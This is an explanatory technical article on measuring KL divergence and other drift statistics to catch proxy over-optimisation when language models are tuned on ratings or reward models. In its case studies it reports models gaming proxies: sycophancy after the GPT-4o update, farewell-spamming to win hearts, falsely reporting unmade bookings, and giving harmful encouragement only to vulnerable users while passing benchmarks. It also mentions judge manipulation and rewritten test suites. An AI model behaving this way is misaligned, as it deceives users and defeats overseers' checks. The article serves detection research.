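# Distribution-shift statistics as detectors of proxy over-optimisation in updated models

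## Proxy over-optimisation and what a drift statistic compares

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and generates text by sampling from them. Developers usually update a model after its first training, and most updates train it to score higher on something measurable, such as user ratings, an automatic grader's marks, or the output of a second model that predicts what people prefer. That score is a proxy for the true quality of the answers, which is what developers want but is harder to measure. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the proxy after true quality has begun to fall.

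A distribution-shift statistic, or drift statistic, measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of an earlier version. Developers can compute it without judging whether any answer is good, which might make it appealing as an early warning but also misleading.

### Updating a model against a proxy

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot for customers with lost parcels, failed payments and refund claims. The version now in service is the reference model, π0. For each customer message x (the prompt), it gives every possible reply y a probability, π0(y|x). Customers can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each reply. The company wants customers' problems solved, but checking whether a problem stayed solved takes days and requires a member of staff. So it tunes the chatbot on the clicks, which produces the updated model, π.

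The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model using the reward model's ratings of its replies. The support company already has a working assistant, so it starts at the second step. Its reward model takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number r(x, y), such as the estimated chance of a thumbs-up. If the data are comparisons between two replies, developers fit the reward model so that the chance of a person preferring one reply grows with how far its score exceeds the other's. The training program then samples replies from the assistant, scores them, and adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable.

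Developers usually add a restraint. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give for the standard method, training looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

over the prompts and over π's own replies. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the updated model's probability to the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving away. One of the drift statistics is therefore already inside many training runs, as a penalty. A developer who later monitors KL divergence is watching a quantity that the training itself was holding down.

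Preference tuning does not use a separate reward model. Its standard form, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with π0 as the reference model. A variant, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, accepts single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, the kind of feedback the support company has. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used this variant in repeated rounds of collecting conversations with the latest model, attaching the feedback and tuning.

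Best-of-n requires no training. The company draws n replies from π0 for each prompt and sends the customer the one with the highest proxy score. π0 could have produced every reply the company sends, and only the frequencies of the replies change.

In practice developers mix these methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta sampled four replies per prompt, updated a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the winning reply, and repeated this with a KL penalty. Their proxy resembles the support company's thumbs button. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a message a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, and optimised for it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety.

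### When the proxy and the quality part company

Wang and colleagues call the difference between an output's true value and its proxy score the proxy gap. Every proxy has such a gap, which becomes harmful when training systematically shifts probability towards outputs that score well but serve people badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard measurement of this effect. It found that true quality first rises with optimisation and later falls, along curves that depend on the optimisation method.

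The Meta experiment shows what over-optimisation can look like in a product. Han and colleagues compared three models with identical training except for the weight on the Love score, which was zero, moderate or aggressive. In a live test, the moderate model drew 9.7% more hearts than the zero-weight model and the aggressive model drew 28% more, but their helpfulness scores were 4% and 16% lower. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with the zero-weight model to 2.0% with the moderate model and 2.8% with the aggressive one. Both Love-tuned models ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the zero-weight model, and some conversations with the aggressive model consisted of one farewell after another. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, so the evidence of decline also rests on a proxy, though one based on annotators' judgements rather than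 users' hearts.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once they are used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

- Regressional Goodhart: picking high proxy scores also picks the proxy's errors, so the true value falls short of the score.
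- Extremal Goodhart: selection moves into a region of unusual proxy values, where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes to raise the proxy by a route that does not lead to the goal.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with different goals, exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

These mechanisms differ in whether they can make things worse or merely disappointing. Take a proxy equal to true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that a reply with proxy score s then has expected true quality

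E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, quality rises by half a point for each extra point on the proxy, so this effect alone never makes quality fall. Because they observed true quality falling, this simple kind of regressional Goodhart could not be the whole explanation, and they attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model keeps favouring length well past the point where it helps.

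Noise is not always so harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Over-optimising is useless under their weak version of Goodhart's law and harmful under their strong version, and long-tailed errors make harm more likely. For the support company, a reward model that is slightly wrong about everything may be safer than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

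The farewells at Meta look like causal Goodhart. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation that had gone well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Producing the farewell earlier does not make the conversation go well. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to show adversarial Goodhart. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists manipulating automated judges and rewriting test suites among the known forms of reward hacking.

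A drift statistic is most likely to detect extremal Goodhart, because the danger grows as outputs move away from those on which the proxy was reliable. In causal Goodhart, the danger need not grow this way. The zero-weight Meta model already produced "bye" in some replies, and training only had to make it more common. Such a change is called reweighting, and it is the hardest case for most of these statistics because the frequencies of outputs change without the model producing anything the reference model could not.

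### Why developers want a measure without labels

Judging true quality takes a lot of data. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating preferences accurately requires many human labels, and even more when effects are small, so they replaced the humans in their study with a large "gold" reward model. Live tests also need a lot of data. The Meta team gave each of its models at least a million prompts from real users, and because hearts are so rare, the 9.7% gain had a p-value of 0.034. Even with that many prompts, the test was evidence only of a modest change in the proxy, which is weaker evidence about the quality it stands for.

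Calculating a drift statistic takes a set of prompts, the two models, and some computing time. The company can do it before any customer uses the new version. It also does not require a separate test for every way an assistant might go bad, which matters because developers tend to lack the test they turn out to need.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o. Among other changes, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Before release, offline evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users in the live test had seemed to like the model, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after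 completing its release.

A drift statistic might not have stopped the release of this update, because people had already noticed that the outputs were different. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had been concerned about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the behaviour felt slightly off. The company still released the update because the evidence it trusted most suggested an improvement.

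### Changed, or worse?

A drift statistic measures whether a model's outputs have changed, not whether they have got worse. Outputs can change or stay the same, and in either case they may or may not be worse, as the support assistant example shows.

| | True quality holds or improves | True quality falls |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs change a lot | The assistant switches from loose paragraphs to numbered steps, and more customers fix their problem. | Replies turn warm, agreeable and final, and close the chat before anyone has traced the parcel. |
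| Outputs change little | An update corrects one wrong opening time. | In one chat in fifty the assistant confirms a refund that the payment system rejected. Other replies stay as they were. |

Large changes that improve a model are routine, because developers train for them. Lambert compares two models' answers to a question about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to predict text, names George W. Bush and then continues into text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms. Almost any measure of distance between their outputs would be large. Gao and colleagues note that one could also perturb a model in directions unrelated to the reward, which would raise KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold score.

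The Meta models are a case of visible change and decline, but how visible the change is depends on what is measured. Average reply length was only 2% lower in the aggressive model than in the zero-weight model. A developer tracking only length would have missed the problem, while counting farewells or closing questions would have revealed it immediately.

A serious decline that comes with only a small measured change is dangerous, because the low reading makes the model seem safe to release. Williams and colleagues produced declines of this sort with simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentions the failure, and after a few rounds of training the model was reporting bookings it had not made. In another setting, a therapy-style chat, only 2% of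 users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The trained model gave such encouragement to those users and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the descriptions of the vulnerable 2% contained hints of gullibility, although the exact hints reportedly did not matter. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in real products, but it does show that ordinary training on ratings can produce such a policy. The benchmark result concerns scores, not distances between output distributions, but averaging a distance over all conversations dilutes the effect in the same way. Gao and colleagues make the corresponding point about KL divergence. They argue, without an experiment, that a very small, well-aimed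 perturbation could substantially change a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

### What goes into the comparison

How much of a change a statistic can register depends partly on access to the models. A company that holds the weights of both can compute the exact probability each gives to any reply, and so the density ratio, π(y|x) divided by π0(y|x), on which KL divergence is based. An outside auditor, or a business that rents its model from a supplier, may have only samples of text. It then has to compare features of the text, using histograms of length or sentiment (the population stability index), average positions in a feature space (maximum mean discrepancy), or the variety of the replies (diversity measures). Samples can be enough if the chosen feature reflects the change. At the rates in the Meta test, a thousand replies from the zero-weight model would contain about 7 with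 "bye", and a thousand from the aggressive one about 28, but a statistic would register this difference only if it used a feature that farewells affect.

The other choice is whether to keep track of the prompts. A per-prompt statistic compares the two models' outputs to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. A pooled statistic puts all outputs together, whichever prompt produced them. If D is the distance in use, then

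per-prompt = average over x of D(π(·|x), π0(·|x))

pooled = D(average over x of π(·|x), average over x of π0(·|x)).

Suppose that half of the support company's customers are entitled to a refund and that half, independently, are insistent. The reference model approves a refund for everyone entitled to one. The updated model, after months of tuning on ratings, approves a refund for everyone who insists. Both approve half of all requests, so a pooled comparison of decisions shows no difference, even though the models disagree on half of the individual requests. More generally, when both models answer the same prompts, the pooled value of KL divergence, the population stability index or maximum mean discrepancy can never exceed the average of its per-prompt values, because opposite changes on different prompts cancel in the pool.

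Pooled statistics are still used because they are easy to get. They need only one reply per prompt, so a company can compute them from last month's and this month's logs. But the two months then contain different customers, and a product recall in between will change the statistic even if the model has not changed. A per-prompt comparison requires running both models on the same prompts and, without access to probabilities, drawing several replies to each. Averaging the per-prompt distances can still hide a large change on a few prompts. If the outputs have changed on only 2% of prompts, the overall average is a fiftieth of the average distance on those prompts, so a developer would do better to look at the prompts with the largest distances.

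OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much a measured shift can depend on how responses are grouped. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The change hardly counts as a decline in the quality of any single answer, and OpenAI did not find it especially alarming at the time. Several months later, its staff broke the traffic down by personality setting. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. Staff found the cause by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with goblins or gremlins.

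## KL divergence from a reference model: definition and estimation

Of the drift statistics, KL divergence makes the most direct use of the two models' probabilities. For one prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π0) = sum over replies y of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ).

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. Replies that are more likely under the updated model than under the reference model contribute positive terms, and those that are less likely contribute negative ones. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every reply the same probability. Developers average this sum over prompts.

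Suppose a customer writes that a parcel is late, and the support assistant has only three possible replies.

| Reply | π0 | π | Density ratio | Log ratio | π × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the parcel | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
| Asks for the order number | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Apologises and says goodbye | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.555 |

The last column adds up to 0.347 nats. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Statistical Divergence Measures* trace the log ratio to a 1951 paper by Kullback and Leibler, who treated it as the information one draw gives for distinguishing two distributions. If the updated model writes the replies, a reader who knows both models but not which one is writing gains an average of 0.347 nats of evidence per reply. Starting from even odds, ten replies typically give odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the updated model.

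### From tokens to whole responses

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which leads to the chain rule:

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the updated model π from the reference model π0 over whole replies is the average, over replies y drawn from π, of the sum over token positions t of KL( π(·|x, y<t) ‖ π0(·|x, y<t) ). Here y<t is the part of the reply before position t.

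Here y<t stands for the tokens before position t, and the marker that ends a reply counts as a token. Both models have to continue the same text, which comes from the updated model.

A divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token reply. Since e³ is about 20, the updated model typically gives its own replies about 20 times the probability that the reference model gives them.

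The per-token average also hides where in the reply the change occurs. Suppose the reference model approves half of a certain kind of refund request, the updated model approves all of them, and the wording is otherwise the same. The whole divergence, 0.69 nats, then comes from the one token that determines whether the request is approved. Averaged over 300 tokens, this is 0.0023 nats, which a slight change of style could also produce. A developer can tell these cases apart by listing the token positions that contribute most to the divergence.

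### Estimating it from samples

The sum can't be computed exactly for real replies, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1500 possible replies of 300 tokens. The usual approach is to draw replies from π, score each one under both models, and average log(π/π0). This plain estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, but noisy. In the parcel example, a single reply gives −0.693, 0 or 1.386, with a standard deviation of 0.89 around the true value of 0.347. A small sample can even give a negative estimate, although KL divergence is never negative.

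A widely used remedy comes from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Let r = π0/π, the inverse of the density ratio. The plain estimator is then −log r. Over replies drawn from π the average of r is normally 1, so adding r − 1 leaves the average unchanged, and it tends to be high when −log r is low. The result is

r − 1 − log r,

which is never negative. For the three parcel replies it gives 0.307, 0 and 0.636. The mean is still 0.347, but the standard deviation drops to 0.26.

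Schulman tested the two estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the plain estimator and 1.42 times for r − 1 − log r. To get within about 10%, a developer would need about 40,000 samples with the plain estimator and 200 with r − 1 − log r. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value, so r − 1 − log r had little advantage. Schulman also tested half the squared log ratio, which overestimated the divergence by 0.2% when the true value was 0.005 and by 25% when it was 0.5.

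The estimator r − 1 − log r varied far more than the plain one in a test on language models, although it is meant to vary less. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The divergence from the untuned model was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16, while r − 1 − log r averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from negative reviews, which the untuned model wrote often and the tuned model very rarely, so r was enormous whenever one was sampled.

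Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, called Rao-Blackwellized after a standard statistical technique. It still draws replies from π, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, instead of using only the sampled token, and sums the results. The estimate is unbiased by the chain rule, it is never negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 0.11. The method adds little computation to generating the text, because the models compute those distributions anyway.

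Storing the full distributions takes a lot of space, because each position needs a number for every token in the vocabulary. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) examines three smaller records: a few extra tokens drawn at each position, the K most likely tokens, or only the token generated. Extra draws preserve the correct gradients on average. The other two change the quantity being measured because they group tokens together, which can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. In the parcel example, distinguishing only farewells from everything else gives 0.311 nats instead of 0.347. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) avoids this by computing the terms for the most likely tokens exactly and estimating the remainder from one token drawn outside that group, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

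A developer may not need to generate any text for a quick check after a small update. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) scores a fixed collection of prompts and replies under both models and takes half the variance of the log ratios. This approximates the KL divergence only if the models are close to each other and to the source of the texts, so it is least reliable after a large change.

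An estimator that measures KL divergence correctly can still work badly as a training penalty. Training software differentiates the estimate to adjust the weights, but this ignores how the samples depend on those weights. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plain log ratio has an average gradient of zero when added directly to the training loss, so it does not systematically restrain the model. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward gives the right gradient. The r − 1 − log r form gives a biased gradient in either place. In the paper's experiments, training was stable with this form in the loss but collapsed with it in the reward. A KL penalty in a training recipe is therefore weak evidence of how far the model moved, and developers should measure the divergence after training.

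### What it needs and what distorts it

Estimating the KL divergence requires at least a set of replies from the updated model and the log-probability of each reply under both models. The company must have kept the reference model's weights, or at least access to its probabilities. A token-by-token comparison also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, as two versions of one model usually do. Neither the text alone nor the probabilities of only a few top tokens are enough.

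According to PyTorch's documentation, r − 1 − log r is an unbiased estimate only on tokens sampled from the model whose probabilities are in the denominator of r. On tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative and looks plausible, but it estimates neither direction of KL divergence. Replies that staff edited before sending would have this problem.

Sampling settings cause a subtler version of this problem. Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's distribution before it draws a token, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose each of the three parcel replies is a single token. At temperature 0 the updated assistant says goodbye every time, and if the developer scores those samples with the ordinary probabilities, the estimate is 1.386 nats, four times the true value. The estimate can also be too low. If the updated probabilities were 0.50,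 0.30 and 0.20, the true divergence would be 0.047, but the estimate at temperature 0 would be log(0.50/0.60), or −0.18.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes negative readings of this kind, which can arise when the software samples only from the k most likely tokens or prevents the model from ending a reply before a minimum length. The guide recommends switching such settings off and sampling from the model's full distribution. A company that wants to know about the replies its customers receive can instead apply the same settings to both models' probabilities. This is also valid, but it measures a different quantity. At temperature 0.5 the divergence in the parcel example is 1.24 nats, so readings at different temperatures are not comparable.

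Differences in software can look like drift. Developers often generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute probabilities for training with another. Both load the same weights, but their probabilities can differ. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level routines, the order of additions and numerical precision. The order can change the result because computers round after each addition.

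Even one program may not reproduce its own output. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The number of requests that the server handled together varied, which changed the order of the additions. With routines that keep this order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

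In a training experiment by the same company, the KL divergence between generating and training software stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, and was exactly 0 once the two matched bit for bit. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), from the developers of a widely used generation program, cites a figure of about 0.013 from the company Fireworks for a GLM-5.2 run in which the reward collapsed. If these figures are averages per token, as is usual, they amount to 0.3 and 3.9 nats over a 300-token reply. A developer who took π's probabilities from one program and π0's from the other could get readings of that size for two identical models. The remedy is to score every reply under both models with the same software. Running the reference model against itself through the whole pipeline shows how much spurious divergence remains.

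The average KL can also look normal during a serious decline in training reward. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the mean difference in log-probability between two programs was small in every batch, while single tokens differed by nearly 1 nat. In one run the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while both the plain estimator and r − 1 − log r stayed nearly flat. These estimates compared the model with a recent snapshot of itself rather than with a fixed reference, and the decline came from numerical mismatch rather than over-optimisation.

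Total KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the replies, because it adds up over tokens. If an update doubles the typical reply from 150 to 300 tokens and the divergence per token stays at 0.01 nats, the total doubles from 1.5 to 3 nats. Hugging Face's guide suggests keeping the total between 0 and 10, and its sample settings cap replies at 32 tokens. Ten nats over 32 tokens is 0.31 per token, a drastic change, whereas over 1,000 tokens it is 0.01 per token.

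### New outputs are expensive, lost outputs are cheap

KL(π ‖ π0) is the average of log(π/π0) over the updated model's replies. It is large when the updated model often produces replies that the reference model almost never did. For example, if the reference model gives a reply once in 10,000 times and the other replies keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is about 0.60 nats when the updated model gives that reply one time in ten, and 3.9 nats when it gives it half the time. If the reference model could not have produced the reply, the divergence is infinite.

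A reply that the updated model has stopped giving has a weight of zero. The only trace it leaves is that the remaining replies become more frequent to fill the gap. If the updated model drops a share d of the reference model's outputs and keeps the rest in proportion, every remaining reply has a density ratio of 1/(1 − d), and so

KL(π ‖ π0) = −log(1 − d).

Removing 10% of a model's outputs gives a KL divergence of 0.105 nats. Removing half gives 0.69, and removing 99% gives only 4.6. The divergence depends on the share of outputs removed, regardless of which ones they are. Suppose that, for a certain kind of payment query, one reply in ten used to warn the customer that the payment had failed. An update that removes every such warning gives a divergence of 0.105 nats on those queries, the same as removing a tenth of the replies at random. Spread over 300 tokens, that is 0.00035 nats per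 token, about a third of the 0.001 that Thinking Machines measured between two programs running the same model.

The r − 1 − log r estimator makes the loss look even smaller. Its correction term, r − 1, assumes that r averages 1 over the updated model's replies. As Amini and colleagues note, this requires the updated model to give some probability to everything the reference model could write. If the updated model has dropped replies that hold a share d of the reference model's probability, r averages only 1 − d, and the estimator is too low by exactly d. For a loss of 10% it gives 0.005 nats instead of 0.105, and for a loss of half, 0.19 instead of 0.69. If the lost replies keep a tiny probability, the estimator is correct on average, but in practice it will usually be too low and occasionally jump. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average in their film-review test to numerical instability.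 Samples that missed replies holding about half of the untuned model's probability would also produce a shortfall of that size. The plain and Rao-Blackwellized estimators do not have this weakness.

The reverse divergence, KL(π0 ‖ π), averages over the reference model's replies, so a company can estimate it by scoring old logs under both models. Unlike KL(π ‖ π0), it is infinite when the updated model drops an output entirely, and it is 0.105 nats when the updated model devotes 10% of its replies to something entirely new. Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric. It averages each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two, and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats.

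| Change from π0 to π | KL(π ‖ π0) | KL(π0 ‖ π) | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 10% of reference outputs | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 |
| Drops half of reference outputs | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| Raises a 1-in-10,000 output to 1 in 10 | 0.596 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| Makes 10% of its replies ones π0 could never give | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 |

The reverse direction is more sensitive to lost warnings or refusals, and it needs no new replies. It is harder to estimate when the loss is nearly complete, because a few old replies with tiny probabilities under the updated model can dominate the average. Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite, but it measures large changes poorly because it cannot exceed about 0.69 nats. Two models whose KL divergence on whole replies is several nats may already be close to that limit, so further drift barely changes the value.

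## How true quality changes as KL divergence grows

A KL reading is useful as a warning only if the developer knows at what divergence true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues tried to find that point by measuring true quality at many divergences, using two optimisation methods and proxies of many sizes.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They took pairs of replies to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

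They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They shifted both scores so that the reference model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall.

These are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 replies, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000, it was an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The highest proxy score rose each time. Although "A sponge" is the correct answer, the gold model scored the pothole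 explanation higher, so its scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R followed one curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α mainly determines the early gain and β the later decline. Both are fitted to gold scores, separately for each method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective.

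Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested its predictions by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found them accurate. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the reference model, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

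Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), which is a KL divergence of α²/(4β²),

and the gain there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak's d. Since KL is the square of d, quality is back at the reference model's level at four times the peak's KL.

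For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

log d = α/β − 1,

and the gain there is β times d. The curve returns to zero at log d = α/β. There d is e times its value at the peak, and KL is e² times, or about 7.4 times.

Dividing each curve by its peak removes α and β and leaves only the shape.

| KL, as a multiple of the peak's KL | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
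|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

With either method, stopping at half the KL divergence where true quality peaks loses less quality than continuing to twice that divergence. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore err on the low side.

Best-of-n seldom reaches the KL values at the bottom of the table, because its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 replies per prompt, it returns to the reference level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in constraint on KL growth.

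### Why no threshold works everywhere

The table is useful only to someone who knows where the peak is. The peak's position depends on α and β, and fitting them requires the same quality scores that a drift statistic is supposed to make unnecessary. Values from another experiment may not apply, because the peak's position changes with the optimisation method, the proxy and the data.

The optimisation method makes the largest difference. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve a model and to over-optimise it. Each training step starts from the model that the last step produced, and in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models. Its best-of-n runs ended at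 about 8.4 nats (n = 12,500), while its reinforcement-learning runs went far beyond 10 nats but mostly stayed below 150. In a similar experiment, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that quality was still improving up to about 50 nats of reinforcement learning.

Suppose the support company sets its limit at 10 nats, the top of the range Hugging Face's guide suggests. That limit would let through practically any best-of-n system, including one well past its peak in true quality, and would block reinforcement-learning runs that were still improving.

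Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is inadequate for comparing how much optimisation different methods apply. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Lambert describes a more modest practical use, in which researchers compare KL between training runs partly because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

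Within one method, a larger proxy moves the peak further out. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could treat α as constant across proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to changes in α/β because the formula gives the logarithm of d at the peak. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, the peak moves from 55 to 403 nats. The same change in the best-of-n formula moves it only from 2.25 to 4 nats. The size of the language model mattered much less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

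More preference data also helps. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times did not. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, true quality is normally distributed over possible replies, and the gain over the reference model is at most

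σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true quality, and p the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the data term, the ceiling grows with the square root of KL, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds the data term, more KL cannot raise the ceiling, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

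Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 replies. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak scores. The exact form is uncertain because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse.

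The test only reweighted fixed pools of replies, leaving trained models and human preferences for future work. A company also can't measure p directly. When the amount of data changes, it can use the formula as a guide to adjusting a budget that has already worked, but not to set the first budget.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows with an example how sparse data can lead to either high or low true quality at the same KL divergence. Of three possible replies, the first has a true quality of 1 and the others 0. The data compare the first reply with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third reply has a 0.27 probability of winning that one comparison by chance. If it does, the fitted reward model rates it infinitely higher than the first.

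Suppose the reference model gives each of three replies a third of the time, and nothing restrains the optimisation. In the unlucky case, the updated model always gives the third reply, and true quality falls from 0.33 to 0. In the lucky case, it always gives the first reply, and true quality rises to 1. In both cases, the KL divergence is log 3, or 1.10 nats.

### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues trained models with KL penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence a model had reached. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. At the same KL divergence, penalised models reached a higher proxy score but not a measurably higher gold score.

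They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, has a built-in restraint that keeps each update close to a recent version of the model. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

Coste and colleagues added errors to a quarter of their preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With a single reward model, a KL penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but considerably lowered the final gold score. Stopping training well before the gold score peaked would have the same effect. They did better by training five reward models and optimising a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. A penalty weight of 0.01 was then enough to eliminate over-optimisation, with no notable loss of quality.

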